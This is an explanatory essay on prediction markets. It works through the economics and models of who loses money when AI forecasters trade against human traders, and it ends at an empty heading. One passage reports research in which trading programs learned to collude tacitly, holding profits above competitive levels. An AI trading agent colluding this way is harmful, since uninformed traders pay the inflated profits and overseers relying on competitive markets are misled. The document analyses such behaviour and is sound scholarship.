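# Who bears the cost when AI forecasters trade against human forecasters

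## How can one forecaster win another's money?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events, such as an election, a central bank's next interest-rate decision or the number of cars a company delivers in a quarter. The two best-known exchanges are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) reports that monthly trading on Kalshi grew from under $1 million in mid-2021 to more than $4.1 billion in February 2026. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts the total for the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion.

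Some traders on these exchanges are now AI forecasters, which are systems (usually a language model with research tools) that estimate the probability of future events. An AI forecaster that trades well makes a profit, which comes from someone else's money. Working out who loses that money requires some knowledge of how the contracts and exchanges work.

### A contract that pays $1

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi quotes the contract's price in cents, from 1 to 99.

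Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains in a certain city on Saturday. If the chance of rain is 60%, the contract pays out on about six such Saturdays in ten, so it is worth 60 cents on average. Anyone who cares only about the average result gains by buying it for less than 60 cents or selling it for more. At 45 cents, these traders would buy, which would push the price up. This is why people usually read the price as a probability. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, treats a price of 40 cents as a market estimate of 40%, so it advises traders to buy Yes if their own estimate is higher and No if it is lower.

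A contract's price only approximates the true chance of the event, because some traders will pay extra to be rid of a risk, some have little cash, and a crowd can share a bias. This gap matters because an AI forecaster cannot expect to gain by buying a contract at a price that already equals the true chance.

### The order book

Traders on Kalshi post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose, and the order book lists the offers still waiting to be accepted. Here is a small invented example for the rain contract.

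| Standing offer | Price of a Yes contract | Number of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| To sell | 63 cents | 400 |
| To sell | 61 cents | 250 |
| To sell | 60 cents | 100 |
| To buy | 56 cents | 150 |
| To buy | 55 cents | 300 |
| To buy | 52 cents | 500 |

Every trade on Kalshi pairs a maker, who has posted a standing offer, with a taker, who accepts it and so trades at once. Anyone can be either. Makers provide the exchange's liquidity, meaning that they stand ready to trade with others, and many of them are small. According to Kalshi's own figures, quoted by Bartlett and O'Hara, large institutional firms supply only about 5% of matched bids. More than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, supply the rest.

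In the rain book, a taker pays 60 cents to buy and gets 56 cents for selling. The 4-cent gap is the spread. If the midpoint, 58 cents, is a fair price, then a taker pays 2 cents, half the spread, to trade at once. Kalshi says makers buy at the lower price, sell soon afterwards at the higher one, and generally hold no opinion about where the price should go.

Larger orders cost more per contract. A taker who wants 300 contracts can buy the first 100 at 60 cents each but must buy the other 200 at 61, and the cheapest offer left in the book is then 61 cents. Traders call this increase price impact.

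Selling Yes at 60 cents is the same as buying No at 40, since exactly one of the two will pay $1. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best bid for Yes is 71 cents and the best offer is 74. For No, the same orders are a best bid of 26 cents and a best offer of 29.

### One trade at 60 cents

Ana thinks rain is likely and wants to buy now. She accepts the offer Ben posted that morning of 100 contracts at 60 cents. Ana deposits $60. Ben, who has in effect bought No at 40 cents, deposits $40. Kalshi collects both stakes in full when they trade and holds them until the event settles, so neither side depends on the other's ability to pay.

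If it rains, Ana receives the $100, which is her own $60 and Ben's $40. If it stays dry, Ben receives the $100 instead and gains Ana's $60. Apart from fees, the exchange neither adds to the $100 nor takes from it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, a paper on an automated Polymarket trader named Raven-Agent, write the profit on a stake of *s* dollars at price *q* as

$$\Pi = s\left(\frac{z}{q} - 1\right)$$

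where *z* is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it does not. Ana's stake of $60 at a price of 0.60 brings her +$40 or −$60. Ben's stake of $40 in No, at a price of 0.40, brings him −$40 or +$60. The two results cancel in both cases.

Their gains and losses also cancel on average. Suppose the true chance of rain was 70%. Ana's expected profit is 0.70 × $40 − 0.30 × $60, or $10, which equals the 10-cent gap between the true chance and the price, times 100 contracts. Ben's expected loss is the same $10. If the true chance was 58%, Ana's expected loss is $2, the half-spread on 100 contracts, and Ben's expected profit is the same $2.

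A single result is weak evidence of who had the better estimate. As Bartlett and O'Hara point out, a maker can price a contract correctly and still lose on most trades. If an event has an 80% chance and the maker sells Yes for 80 cents, about four in five sales will lose money. The maker still breaks even on average, because the four losses are 20 cents each and the one gain is 80 cents.

### Where the profits come from

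Traders can resell contracts before the event, which makes the money harder to follow but doesn't change the total. Suppose a new weather report comes out on Friday and Ana sells her 100 contracts to Cleo for 75 cents each, making a $15 profit. If Saturday is dry, Cleo loses $75 and Ben gains $60. If it rains, Cleo gains $25 and Ben loses $40. Including Ana's $15, the gains and losses sum to zero in both cases. Each resale only moves money from one trader to another, and the final payment comes from the original $100.

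Two things can break the balance among traders. The exchange takes fees out, and a sponsor may put a subsidy in. With π for each trader's profit after both, *F* for total fees and *S* for total subsidies, the accounting rule is

$$\sum_i \pi_i + F - S = 0$$

If the exchange charges Ana $1 and a sponsor pays Ben 50 cents for posting his offer, Ana gains $39 and Ben loses $39.50 if it rains and neither has resold. Their profits sum to −$0.50, and adding the $1 fee and subtracting the 50-cent subsidy gives zero. Interest that an exchange pays on deposits also counts as a subsidy.

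Kalshi has a subsidy of roughly this kind, the Liquidity Incentive Program, which pays ordinary members for standing orders that improve the order book. However, Bartlett and O'Hara describe the pool as small, fixed and negligible compared with what makers earn from trading.

*Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris, 2015) explains that investing in shares is zero-sum only relative to the market's overall return, so if some investors beat the market, others must fall short of it. Shareholders as a group can still grow richer because companies earn money. An event contract has no earnings behind it, so its traders as a group can come out ahead only if a sponsor pays them.

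An AI forecaster's profit must therefore come from the makers whose offers it accepts or the takers who accept its own offers, although part of it may come from a sponsor who has put money into the market. Any of these parties may itself be a machine, but many of Kalshi's makers are small, so the maker may well be a person with a modest account. A maker who loses to better-informed traders can try to recover the money from everyone else through the spread. *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models this mechanism.

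The rule covers only money, and a contract that loses money on average can still be worth buying. A caterer with an outdoor wedding on Saturday might buy a contract that pays out if it rains, and be glad of the insurance despite the average loss.

### Informed and uninformed traders

Informed traders are likely to win money from uninformed ones. An informed trader has a better estimate of the outcome than the current price, whether through inside knowledge, research or a better model. An uninformed trader's orders carry no information beyond the price, even if the trader believes they do.

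The clearest cases involve inside knowledge. In February 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Amazon founder Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bartlett and O'Hara, citing *Wall Street Journal* reporting, recount that his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity brothers traded on the information. The price of Yes fell from roughly 70 cents to 30 as they bought No, and the contract settled at No.

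Research can legitimately give a forecaster the same advantage, and it is the route open to an AI forecaster, but reading a lot is not enough. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models traded on live exchanges, and the amount of research a model did was not correlated with its results. A system is still uninformed if it searches the web for an hour and ends with a worse estimate than the market price.

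A person can go from being an informed trader to an uninformed one when only the price changes. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, the price of Yes is 60 cents and a careful amateur estimates 65%. The amateur is informed and profits on average by buying Yes. Now an AI forecaster buys Yes until the price reaches 70 cents. The amateur, still at 65%, thinks No is worth 35 cents, buys it at 30, and on average loses the cost of trading.

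In standard theories of trading, informed traders usually win money from "liquidity traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to information, such as rebalancing a portfolio. Bartlett and O'Hara argue that nobody trades event contracts to rebalance. That is probably a little too strong, since some people hold investments that depend on the same events. They replace liquidity traders with people who have a belief about the outcome but no specific information about it, and this seems right for most of the trading. They liken these people to Walter Bagehot's "quasi-informed" traders (1971), who wrongly think they know something about the outcome.

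"Walter Bagehot" was a pseudonym of the financial writer Jack Treynor, according to INET, an economics institute. *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022) summarizes his article from the market maker's side. The market maker generally loses to informed traders, and gains both from people who wrongly think they have special information and from people trading for ordinary investment purposes.

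*The Only Game in Town* (Treynor, 1995 reprint) suggests that people keep trading while quasi-informed because of a mistake in reasoning. Some investors forget the spread, so they assume that a random pick is as likely to gain as to lose and that a pick based on any information must do better than break even. In the rain book, where the true chance is 58%, someone who tosses a coin to choose a side pays 60 cents for a Yes contract worth 58, or 44 cents for a No contract worth 42. Either way the average loss is 2 cents, and a little information does not recover it if the price already reflects that information.

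Nobody can directly observe what a trader knows, so Bartlett and O'Hara suggest looking at behaviour. Informed traders all end up on one side and keep trading until the price reaches the true value, while uninformed traders can be on both sides. This signal is noisy, partly because a program that splits one large order into many small ones also produces a run of one-sided trades, which may carry no information.

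### AI forecasters and trading bots

Programs of that kind are trading bots, a term for any program that places orders automatically, even if it doesn't forecast anything. An AI forecaster estimates probabilities and may or may not trade.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 blog essay, describes the usual AI forecaster as a leading language model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process. Its author asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to run. It estimated a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, but did not trade on the estimate.

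A bot can trade without forecasting anything. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a product that Public, a New York investing app, launched in September 2026. A customer describes a strategy, Public's AI turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves them. The rules then run as code and can trade Kalshi contracts only on the conditions the customer chose. A rule that buys whenever the price drops below 40 cents, for example, contains no estimate of anything.

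Raven-Agent does both jobs and keeps them apart. One module estimates the probability *p* that a contract will pay. Separate code, which the language model cannot override, chooses the trades and sets each stake at a quarter of the "Kelly" bet, a formula for the stake that maximises long-run growth when the odds are known:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p-q}{1-q}\cdot W$$

Here *W* is the money in the account. A forecaster with $1,000 who estimates a 70% chance when the price is 60 cents would stake $62.50, or less if further caps apply. When Wang and colleagues replayed one archive of forecasts under five trading rules, the results ranged from a loss of 55.5% of the money staked to a gain of 15.9%. The archive held only a few dozen trades, but the forecasts were the same each time, so the differences came from the rules. Profit alone is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

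Zhang and colleagues gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of it. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

The six models lost about $13,600 in all, which went to the traders opposite them and to Kalshi in fees. The founder's $2 million gain came from other accounts on the exchange. Who owned those accounts, and would they have kept the money if no AI forecaster had been trading?

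## Why might informed trading leave other people no worse off?

Defenders of informed trading would argue that it leaves other people no worse off, because those who lost to the AI forecaster would have traded anyway, at prices no better than the ones they got.

The argument comes from an older dispute about company insiders. In 1966 the law professor Henry Manne published *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*, which defended insiders who trade on news before the public hears it. More than 20 years later, Manne wrote in *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information* that the book had come to set the agenda for the debate.

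Two law professors, Macey and Enriques, restate the claim in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026) and cite Manne for it. They argue that most people who trade with an insider trade at the market price for reasons of their own, such as rebalancing a portfolio. An insider's buying raises the price, so people selling get more, and an insider's selling lowers it, so people buying pay less. Suppose a share trades at $50 and an unannounced discovery will raise it to $60. An insider's buying lifts the price to $52. A retiree who had already planned to sell that day gets $52 instead of $50, and would have missed the rise to $60 anyway.

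In the strongest version of the argument for event contracts, an AI forecaster's trades move the price toward the true chance of the event. Uninformed traders who would place the same orders with or without the AI forecaster then trade, as a group, at prices at least as good for them as they would get without it. The argument does not cover market makers.

### The case for the claim

One argument is that uninformed traders choose without knowing who is on the other side. Ana paid 60 cents for her rain contracts because she thought rain was likely. If an AI forecaster had posted the 60-cent offer instead of Ben, she would have bought from it, paid the same $60 and faced the same weather. The seller's identity therefore doesn't change her result at a given price, though the price on offer might have been different with an AI forecaster in the market.

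Uninformed orders may also fall evenly on both sides of a wrong price. Suppose the true chance is 37% and the price is 45 cents. People who buy Yes lose 8 cents on average. People who buy No gain 8 cents on average, because they pay 55 cents for a 63% chance of winning a dollar. If the orders split evenly, the group breaks even however wrong the price is. In Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018), the economist David Glasner considers a version in which insiders profit only from market analysts and take nothing from people who trade at random. He is unsure about that, but certain that the insiders' profits come from other traders of some kind.

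A formula covers both the even and the uneven case. Let *p* be the true chance, *m* the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, *h* half the spread and *b* the share of uninformed takers who buy Yes. Their average loss per contract is

$$L = h + (2b-1)(m-p)$$

With an even split, *b* is one half, the second term disappears and the group loses only the half-spread.

The third argument is that informed trading can reduce the losses of people who are biased toward one side. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi contracts about a particular company or person, when priced in the forties, settled Yes only 37% of the time. An optimist who pays 45 cents for such a contract loses 8 cents on average. If an AI forecaster's selling has already lowered the price to 40 cents, the optimist loses only 3. The optimist might buy more at the lower price, but would have to buy about 267 contracts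 at 40 cents to lose as much as on 100 contracts at 45.

This benefit depends on uninformed traders buying the overpriced side. A pessimist who has no better evidence than the optimist but buys No at 55 cents gains 8 cents on average. After the correction, No costs 60 cents and the pessimist gains only 3 on average.

### The defence from better forecasts

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years. "You want them trading," he told Fortune (2026) about insiders. In *Why Prediction Markets Need Insider Trading* (2026), he defends insiders on the grounds that the point of these markets is to get information, so nobody should trade without thinking they have some.

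Three business-law professors, Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk, extend this to forecasting models in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026). They would let a researcher who builds a better model trade on it freely, because the resulting forecast benefits everyone, not only the winning trader. This is a good argument for allowing AI forecasters to trade, but it doesn't settle who pays them. As Macey and Enriques point out, many of the people who use the forecasts, such as journalists and public officials, never trade.

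In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2007) does not claim that the losers are unharmed. He writes that an ordinary person who trades with better-informed traders "will lose on average". He makes the same point about hedge funds. When a fund beats the market before costs, its investors may gain nothing after paying for the analysis, but the people on the other side of its trades still lose. He says speculative markets work partly because people who know they are poorly informed stay away, while those who don't know it lose money and leave.

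Hanson also suggests a remedy for stock markets. Exchanges would sort traders into levels by how well informed they are, and a trader would have to announce a trade, perhaps an hour ahead, before trading with someone at a lower level. He would count hedge funds and university endowments as better informed, along with insiders, and a successful AI forecaster would seem to qualify too. The drawback is that other people could act on the announcement first, which would leave less profit to pay for the research.

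### Someone ends up with less

Law professor William Wang has the most direct reply to Manne, which he calls the "law of conservation of securities" and explains in *The Importance of “The Law of Conservation of Securities”* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). Suppose an insider sells 100 shares just before bad news. When the news comes out, the insider has 100 fewer shares than if they had not sold, so other people must have 100 more. Either the sale induced someone to buy, or it pre-empted someone who would otherwise have sold. Those people bear the loss. They may not include the person who bought the insider's shares, who might have bought from someone else anyway.

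Unlike shares, event contracts are not fixed in number, because an exchange creates new ones whenever two traders agree on a price. Wang notes that his result does not need a fixed number of shares, so it carries over easily to event contracts. Every Yes contract has a matching No, so if an AI forecaster holds 500 No contracts at settlement, everyone else together must hold 500 more Yes than No. Apart from fees and subsidies, the other traders as a group would have broken even without the AI forecaster, but with it they lose exactly what it wins.

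So the claim can hold for some of the other traders but not for all of them together. In an invented example, the true chance of Yes is 37%, and makers have standing offers to buy 100 Yes contracts at each price from 45 cents down to 41. An AI forecaster fills all of these offers by selling 500 contracts. Optimists then buy 400 contracts from the makers at 40 cents, instead of the 45 cents they would otherwise have paid. The table gives average results, ignoring fees and the spread.

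| | Without the AI forecaster | With the AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | −$32 | −$12 |
| Makers | +$32 | −$18 |
| AI forecaster | – | +$30 |

The optimists are $20 better off, as the defence predicts. The makers are $50 worse off, and that $50 pays for both the AI forecaster's profit and the optimists' saving.

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026 for signs of inside information and estimated about $143 million in anomalous profit. They describe this much-quoted sum as a transfer from uninformed retail participants, but their screen identifies suspicious winners and does not trace the losers. In the table above, the uninformed optimists gained and the makers paid.

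John Anderson, another law professor, objects that under Wang's law even innocent trades cause harm. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What's the Harm in Issuer-Licensed Insider Trading?* (2015), he imagines a student who buys ten Apple shares because she likes her new iPhone. The next day Apple unveils a watch and the share price soars. By Wang's reasoning, she has harmed whoever sold to her or missed the chance to buy. Anderson concludes that this cannot be harm in any morally interesting sense.

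Wang accepts that the law applies to ordinary traders who succeed in finding mispriced shares. But he thinks market makers and the public react far more strongly to insiders, because insiders are rarely wrong and ordinary traders often are. I would put an AI forecaster between the two.

 A good one works from public information and makes mistakes, but fewer of them than most of the people it trades with.

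### Why a rational trader would stay away

The defence assumes that uninformed traders place the same orders whoever else is in the market. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove that fully rational traders would not. In their no-trade theorem, traders have already made every exchange from which both sides could gain, and each then receives private information. The theorem assumes that traders agree on how to interpret evidence, that none of them likes risk, and that everyone knows the proposed trade is acceptable to everyone, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, no trade can make anyone expect to be better off, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all.

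The proof works by contradiction. If private news could lead to a trade that everyone accepted and someone strictly preferred, the traders could have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever such news arrived. That agreement would have been an improvement, but the first round of trading had left no improvements to make.

The paper illustrates the reasoning with two traders, here called Dee and Eli. They consider an even $1 bet that Dee wins if an event happens and Eli wins if it does not. The evidence can take five forms, and each trader can only partly tell which form it has taken.

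| Evidence | Probability of this evidence | Chance of the event | What Dee knows | What Eli knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. Dee knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Eli knows only that it is 2 or 3. Given what they know, each has a two-thirds chance of winning, so they bet if they think no further.

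If Dee is rational, she considers when Eli would accept the bet. He would refuse if he knew the evidence was 1, since the event would then be 80% likely. So if Dee knew it was 1 or 2 and Eli accepted, it would have to be 2, and she would have only a 25% chance of winning. She should therefore refuse. By the same reasoning, Eli should refuse when he knows it is 4 or 5. Both would bet only when the evidence is 3, which gives each of them exactly a 50% chance of winning. The bet is then worth nothing to either of them, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

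Ana's profit or loss depends only on the price and whether it rains. But in deciding whether to buy, she should consider who might be selling, because the seller's willingness to sell at 60 cents is evidence about the weather.

Millions of dollars change hands on these exchanges every day, so some of the theorem's conditions must fail there. The caterer, for example, wants insurance against rain. Other people enjoy betting, read the same evidence differently, or never ask why someone is willing to take the other side. Those who never ask are the most likely to regret the trade if someone explained it to them.

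The theorem also raises a problem for the supply of forecasts. In a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), Milgrom and Stokey ask why traders would gather information if they could not profit from it. Research costs money, and unless a sponsor pays for it, someone has to lose money to the people who do it. Macey and Enriques accept this for prediction markets and describe uninformed traders' losses as the subsidy that pays for accurate prices.

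### Worse off than what?

Whether informed trading leaves someone "no worse off" depends on what their situation is compared with, and the two sides of this debate often have different comparisons in mind. Wang separates two harms from an insider's trade by comparing it with two alternatives. If the insider had disclosed the news, the buyer would not have bought at all. If the insider had kept quiet and not traded, the buyer might have bought the same shares from someone else.

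A third possible baseline is trading at a fair price, meaning a price equal to the event's true probability, with no spread. The table applies all three baselines to traders in a market where an AI forecaster has already moved the price. Results are averages per contract, and the amateur's results exclude trading costs.

| Trader | Against the same market without the AI forecaster | Against not trading | Against a fair price |
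|---|---|---|---|
| An optimist buys Yes at 40 cents, down from 45, when the true chance is 37% | 5 cents better | 3 cents worse | 3 cents worse |
| The careful amateur would have bought Yes at 60 cents, but buys No at 30 once the AI forecaster has raised Yes to 70, the true chance | 10 cents worse, since Yes at 60 would have gained 10 | Even | Even |
| The caterer buys Yes at 60 cents, down from 64, when the true chance is 58% | 4 cents better | 2 cents poorer, but insured | 2 cents worse |

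The right comparison for deciding who bears the cost is with the same market without the AI forecaster, because only that comparison shows the forecaster's effect on people. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody observes what prices would have been without the forecaster. Trading records show how much each account won or lost, which compares trading with not trading. Heavy losses among ordinary users are therefore compatible with the claim that the AI forecaster left them no worse off, since they might have lost more without it.

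### What the defence assumes

Measured against the same market, the claim that uninformed traders are no worse off holds only under several assumptions, which evidence can test:

- The AI forecaster is informed. If its estimates are worse than the price, it pushes the price away from the truth.
- Uninformed traders split evenly or lean the wrong way. If they lean the right way, a better price takes away their gains.
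- The correction arrives early enough to help. A bot that accepts outdated offers a second before everyone else reacts to the news takes money from makers and gives later traders almost nothing.
- No human would have made the same correction. If one would have, uninformed traders get the same price either way, and the AI forecaster's profit comes partly from the person it beat to the trade.
- Uninformed traders do not respond to a lower price by trading so much more that their total losses rise.

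The most important assumption is that liquidity providers do not change their prices. In the example with the optimists, they went from an average gain of $32 to an average loss of $18, and nobody would keep posting the same offers at a loss. To break even on the same trades, they would have to charge the optimists 44.5 cents instead of 40, which would remove nearly all of the benefit. Macey and Enriques concede that informed trading widens spreads in prediction markets and that uninformed participants pay more to trade.

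## How do liquidity providers pass on what they lose?

An order from an AI forecaster looks like any other order, so makers cannot charge AI forecasters more without charging everyone more. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes Treynor, who pointed out that a wider spread both reduces the maker's losses to informed traders and raises its gains from everyone else.

### The break-even spread

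Glosten and Milgrom worked out how wide the spread has to be. In their model, a maker posts one buying price and one selling price. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves. The maker has no costs and doesn't mind risk. Rivals would undercut any price that made a profit on average, so the maker sets prices that break even on average.

Their example uses shares and insiders who know the true value. The same reasoning works for event contracts and AI forecasters that are often, but not always, right. Suppose public information gives a contract a 50% chance of paying $1. A fraction *a* of takers are AI forecasters, and each picks the winning side with probability *q* (here an accuracy, not a price). The other takers are uninformed and buy Yes or No at random.

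If the event is going to happen, the chance that the next taker buys Yes is

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{Yes}) = aq + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

The first term covers AI forecasters who picked correctly and the second covers uninformed takers who happened to buy. If the event is not going to happen, only mistaken AI forecasters and uninformed takers buy Yes:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{No}) = a(1-q) + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

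These two chances add up to 1, and both outcomes were equally likely to begin with, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{buy}) = aq + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + a\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is what a Yes contract is worth on average once someone has chosen to buy it, so it is the lowest price at which the maker can sell without losing money. By the same reasoning, the most the maker can pay for a Yes contract is ½ − *a*(*q* − ½). The half-spread is therefore

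$$h = a\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 20% of takers are AI forecasters and they are right 70% of the time, *h* is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 4 cents. The maker sells Yes at 54 cents and buys it at 46. An uninformed taker pays 54 cents for a Yes or No contract worth 50 on average and loses 4. An AI forecaster pays 54 cents for a contract worth 70 on average and gains 16. Among 100 takers, the 80 uninformed ones lose $3.20 in total and the 20 AI forecasters gain $3.20, so the maker breaks even.

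Without the AI forecasters, the maker would buy and sell at 50 cents, and the uninformed takers would lose nothing on average. So in this model the uninformed takers pay the AI forecasters' whole profit. This reverses the claim that informed trading leaves them no worse off, and the only change is that makers now adjust their prices.

*Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives the same straight-line relationship from a few general assumptions. The part of the spread that covers losses to informed traders is proportional to their share of trading times their gain per trade. The table gives the half-spread for a contract with a 50% chance.

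| Share of takers who are AI forecasters | Right 60% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 cents | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 20% | 2 cents | 4 cents | 8 cents |
| 50% | 5 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents |

The spread also affects people whose forecasts are slightly better than the price. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) traces this point to Copeland and Galai, who compared posting prices to giving away an option, which a trader uses only when it is worth something. An informed trader whose advantage is smaller than the spread doesn't trade. Suppose an amateur picks the right side 53% of the time. On average, the amateur would gain 3 cents per contract at a price of 50 cents but lose 1 cent at 54 cents, and so stays out at the higher price. The AI forecasters have cost this person 3 cents per contract, a loss that doesn't appear in any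 trading record.

### Wide spreads early, accurate prices later

The 4-cent half-spread applies only to the first trade. If the first taker buys, the maker thinks Yes has a 54% chance and posts new prices of about 50 and 58 cents. If the event is going to happen and the AI forecasters' mistakes are independent, purchases will outnumber sales and the price will drift toward $1. The spread shrinks as the maker becomes more certain of the outcome.

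Prices absorb insiders' information faster when there are more insiders. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, doubling a small share of insiders roughly doubles the spread at each stage, but the price absorbs the insiders' information in about a quarter as many trades. Vives (2009) concludes in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* that a market with more insiders starts with a wider spread but may not have a wider one later.

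Whether a larger share of AI forecasters increases uninformed takers' losses depends on how long the market lasts. Suppose each taker trades one contract and AI forecasters are right 70% of the time. In a market that ends after 20 takers, the uninformed ones lose about 60 cents in total if AI forecasters are 20% of takers, and about 80 cents if they are 40%. In a market that lasts until the price has nearly reached the outcome, uninformed takers lose about $6.90 in total at 20% and about $2.60 at 40%. If the AI forecasters all make the same mistakes, the price settles at their shared estimate instead of the truth.

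### Paying through price impact

An AI forecaster with a large account can buy thousands of contracts, but large orders reveal information, since a forecaster buys more when the price is further from its estimate. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how an informed trader should handle this.

In Kyle's model, one informed trader knows an asset's value, *V*. Everyone else knows only that its average is *P*₀ and its standard deviation is σ_V. The informed trader orders *x* units, and uninformed traders together order *u* units, a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ_U. Negative orders are sales. Competing market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*, and set the price *P* equal to the asset's average value given that total.

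Suppose makers raise the price by λ for each unit in the total order. The informed trader then expects a profit of (*V* − *P*₀ − λ*x*)*x*, which is largest when

$$x = \frac{V - P_0}{2\lambda}$$

Makers know that the informed trader will do this, and they choose λ so that the price is right on average. Only one value of λ satisfies both sides:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_U}$$

For an event contract, *V* can stand for an AI forecaster's estimate of the chance. Suppose the price is 50 cents, σ_V is 20 cents and σ_U is 1,000 contracts. Then λ is 1 cent per 100 contracts. An AI forecaster that estimates 70% buys 1,000 contracts, which raises the price to 60 cents on average. It makes an average of 10 cents per contract, or $100 in total. It doesn't buy more because a larger order would raise the price of every contract in it.

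The makers' break-even condition shows who pays. Makers take the other side of the total order, and they earn nothing on average:

$$E[(P - V)(x + u)] = 0$$

Separating the two kinds of order gives

$$E[(V - P)\,x] = E[(P - V)\,u]$$

The informed trader's expected profit, on the left side, equals the uninformed traders' expected loss, on the right. The proof uses only the market makers' break-even condition, not the exact price rule.

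When uninformed traders happen to buy 1,000 more contracts than they sell, makers raise the price by 10 cents because the orders might be informed. The uninformed traders overpay by 10 cents on 1,000 contracts, or $100. Their average loss is λσ_U², which equals σ_Vσ_U/2 and is also $100 here.

Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, proved that Kyle's solution is the only one in this model. They also showed that, as long as makers price the orders correctly, no other strategy could take more from uninformed traders than Kyle's, which takes half of σ_V × σ_U.

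Kyle also found that doubling the amount of uninformed trading doubles the informed trader's profit and leaves the price just as accurate. A rush of casual traders into a market would therefore raise an AI forecaster's profit without making the price more accurate. When there are many rounds of trading, a lone informed trader reveals the information gradually, and in the limit of continuous trading earns twice as much as in a single round, or $200 in the example.

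### Rivals with the same information

A lone AI forecaster holds back to protect its own price. If several have the same estimate, each ignores the harm that its orders do to the others, so together they buy more and push the price closer to their estimate. With *N* of them, the uninformed traders' expected loss is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N+1}\,\sigma_V\,\sigma_U$$

The table uses the same numbers as before.

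| AI forecasters with the same estimate | Uninformed traders' total loss | Profit of each AI forecaster | Average price when the estimate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 60.0 cents |
| 2 | $94.28 | $47.14 | 63.3 cents |
| 10 | $57.50 | $5.75 | 68.2 cents |

A second AI forecaster reduces the uninformed traders' loss by less than $6, but ten reduce it by more than 40% compared with one. The cost of forecasting limits how many can trade profitably. If each forecast costs $8, as the FutureSearch forecast about colds did, seven AI forecasters can cover their costs, but an eighth would reduce each one's trading profit to $7.86, less than the forecast costs. The uninformed traders' loss therefore stays at about $66.

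Repeated trading makes competition much stronger. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) finds that rivals with the same private information reveal most of it very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, they reveal it immediately, and orders no longer move the price. A lone forecaster would make $200 then, while rivals would make almost nothing.

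All of this assumes that the rivals know the same thing. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev, 2025) models two traders who each have a separate estimate with its own errors. If those errors are as large as the uncertainty about the value, a lone forecaster costs uninformed traders about $71 and two cost them $80, because the second one brings new information. AI forecasters that run on the same language model and read the same websites probably make more similar estimates than these two traders, so competition between them should reduce uninformed traders' total losses. Forecasters that do different research may increase those losses.

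The rivals must also compete with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let several informed trading programs learn by trial and error in a repeated version of Kyle's market. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating. In some conditions, they learned to trade cautiously and to punish a large price move by trading aggressively for a while. In others, a flaw in how they learned made them cautious. Aggressive trading has more variable results, so a program was more likely to have a bad run with it and abandon it permanently.

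If AI forecasters coordinated perfectly, the uninformed traders' loss in the example would go back up to $100. However, the programs in the experiment all had identical settings and used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, so the result may not carry over to forecasters built on language models. High profits also don't prove collusion, because Banerjee and colleagues show that competing traders can earn more than colluding ones when traders are very unsure how much uninformed trading to expect.

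### When uninformed traders can leave

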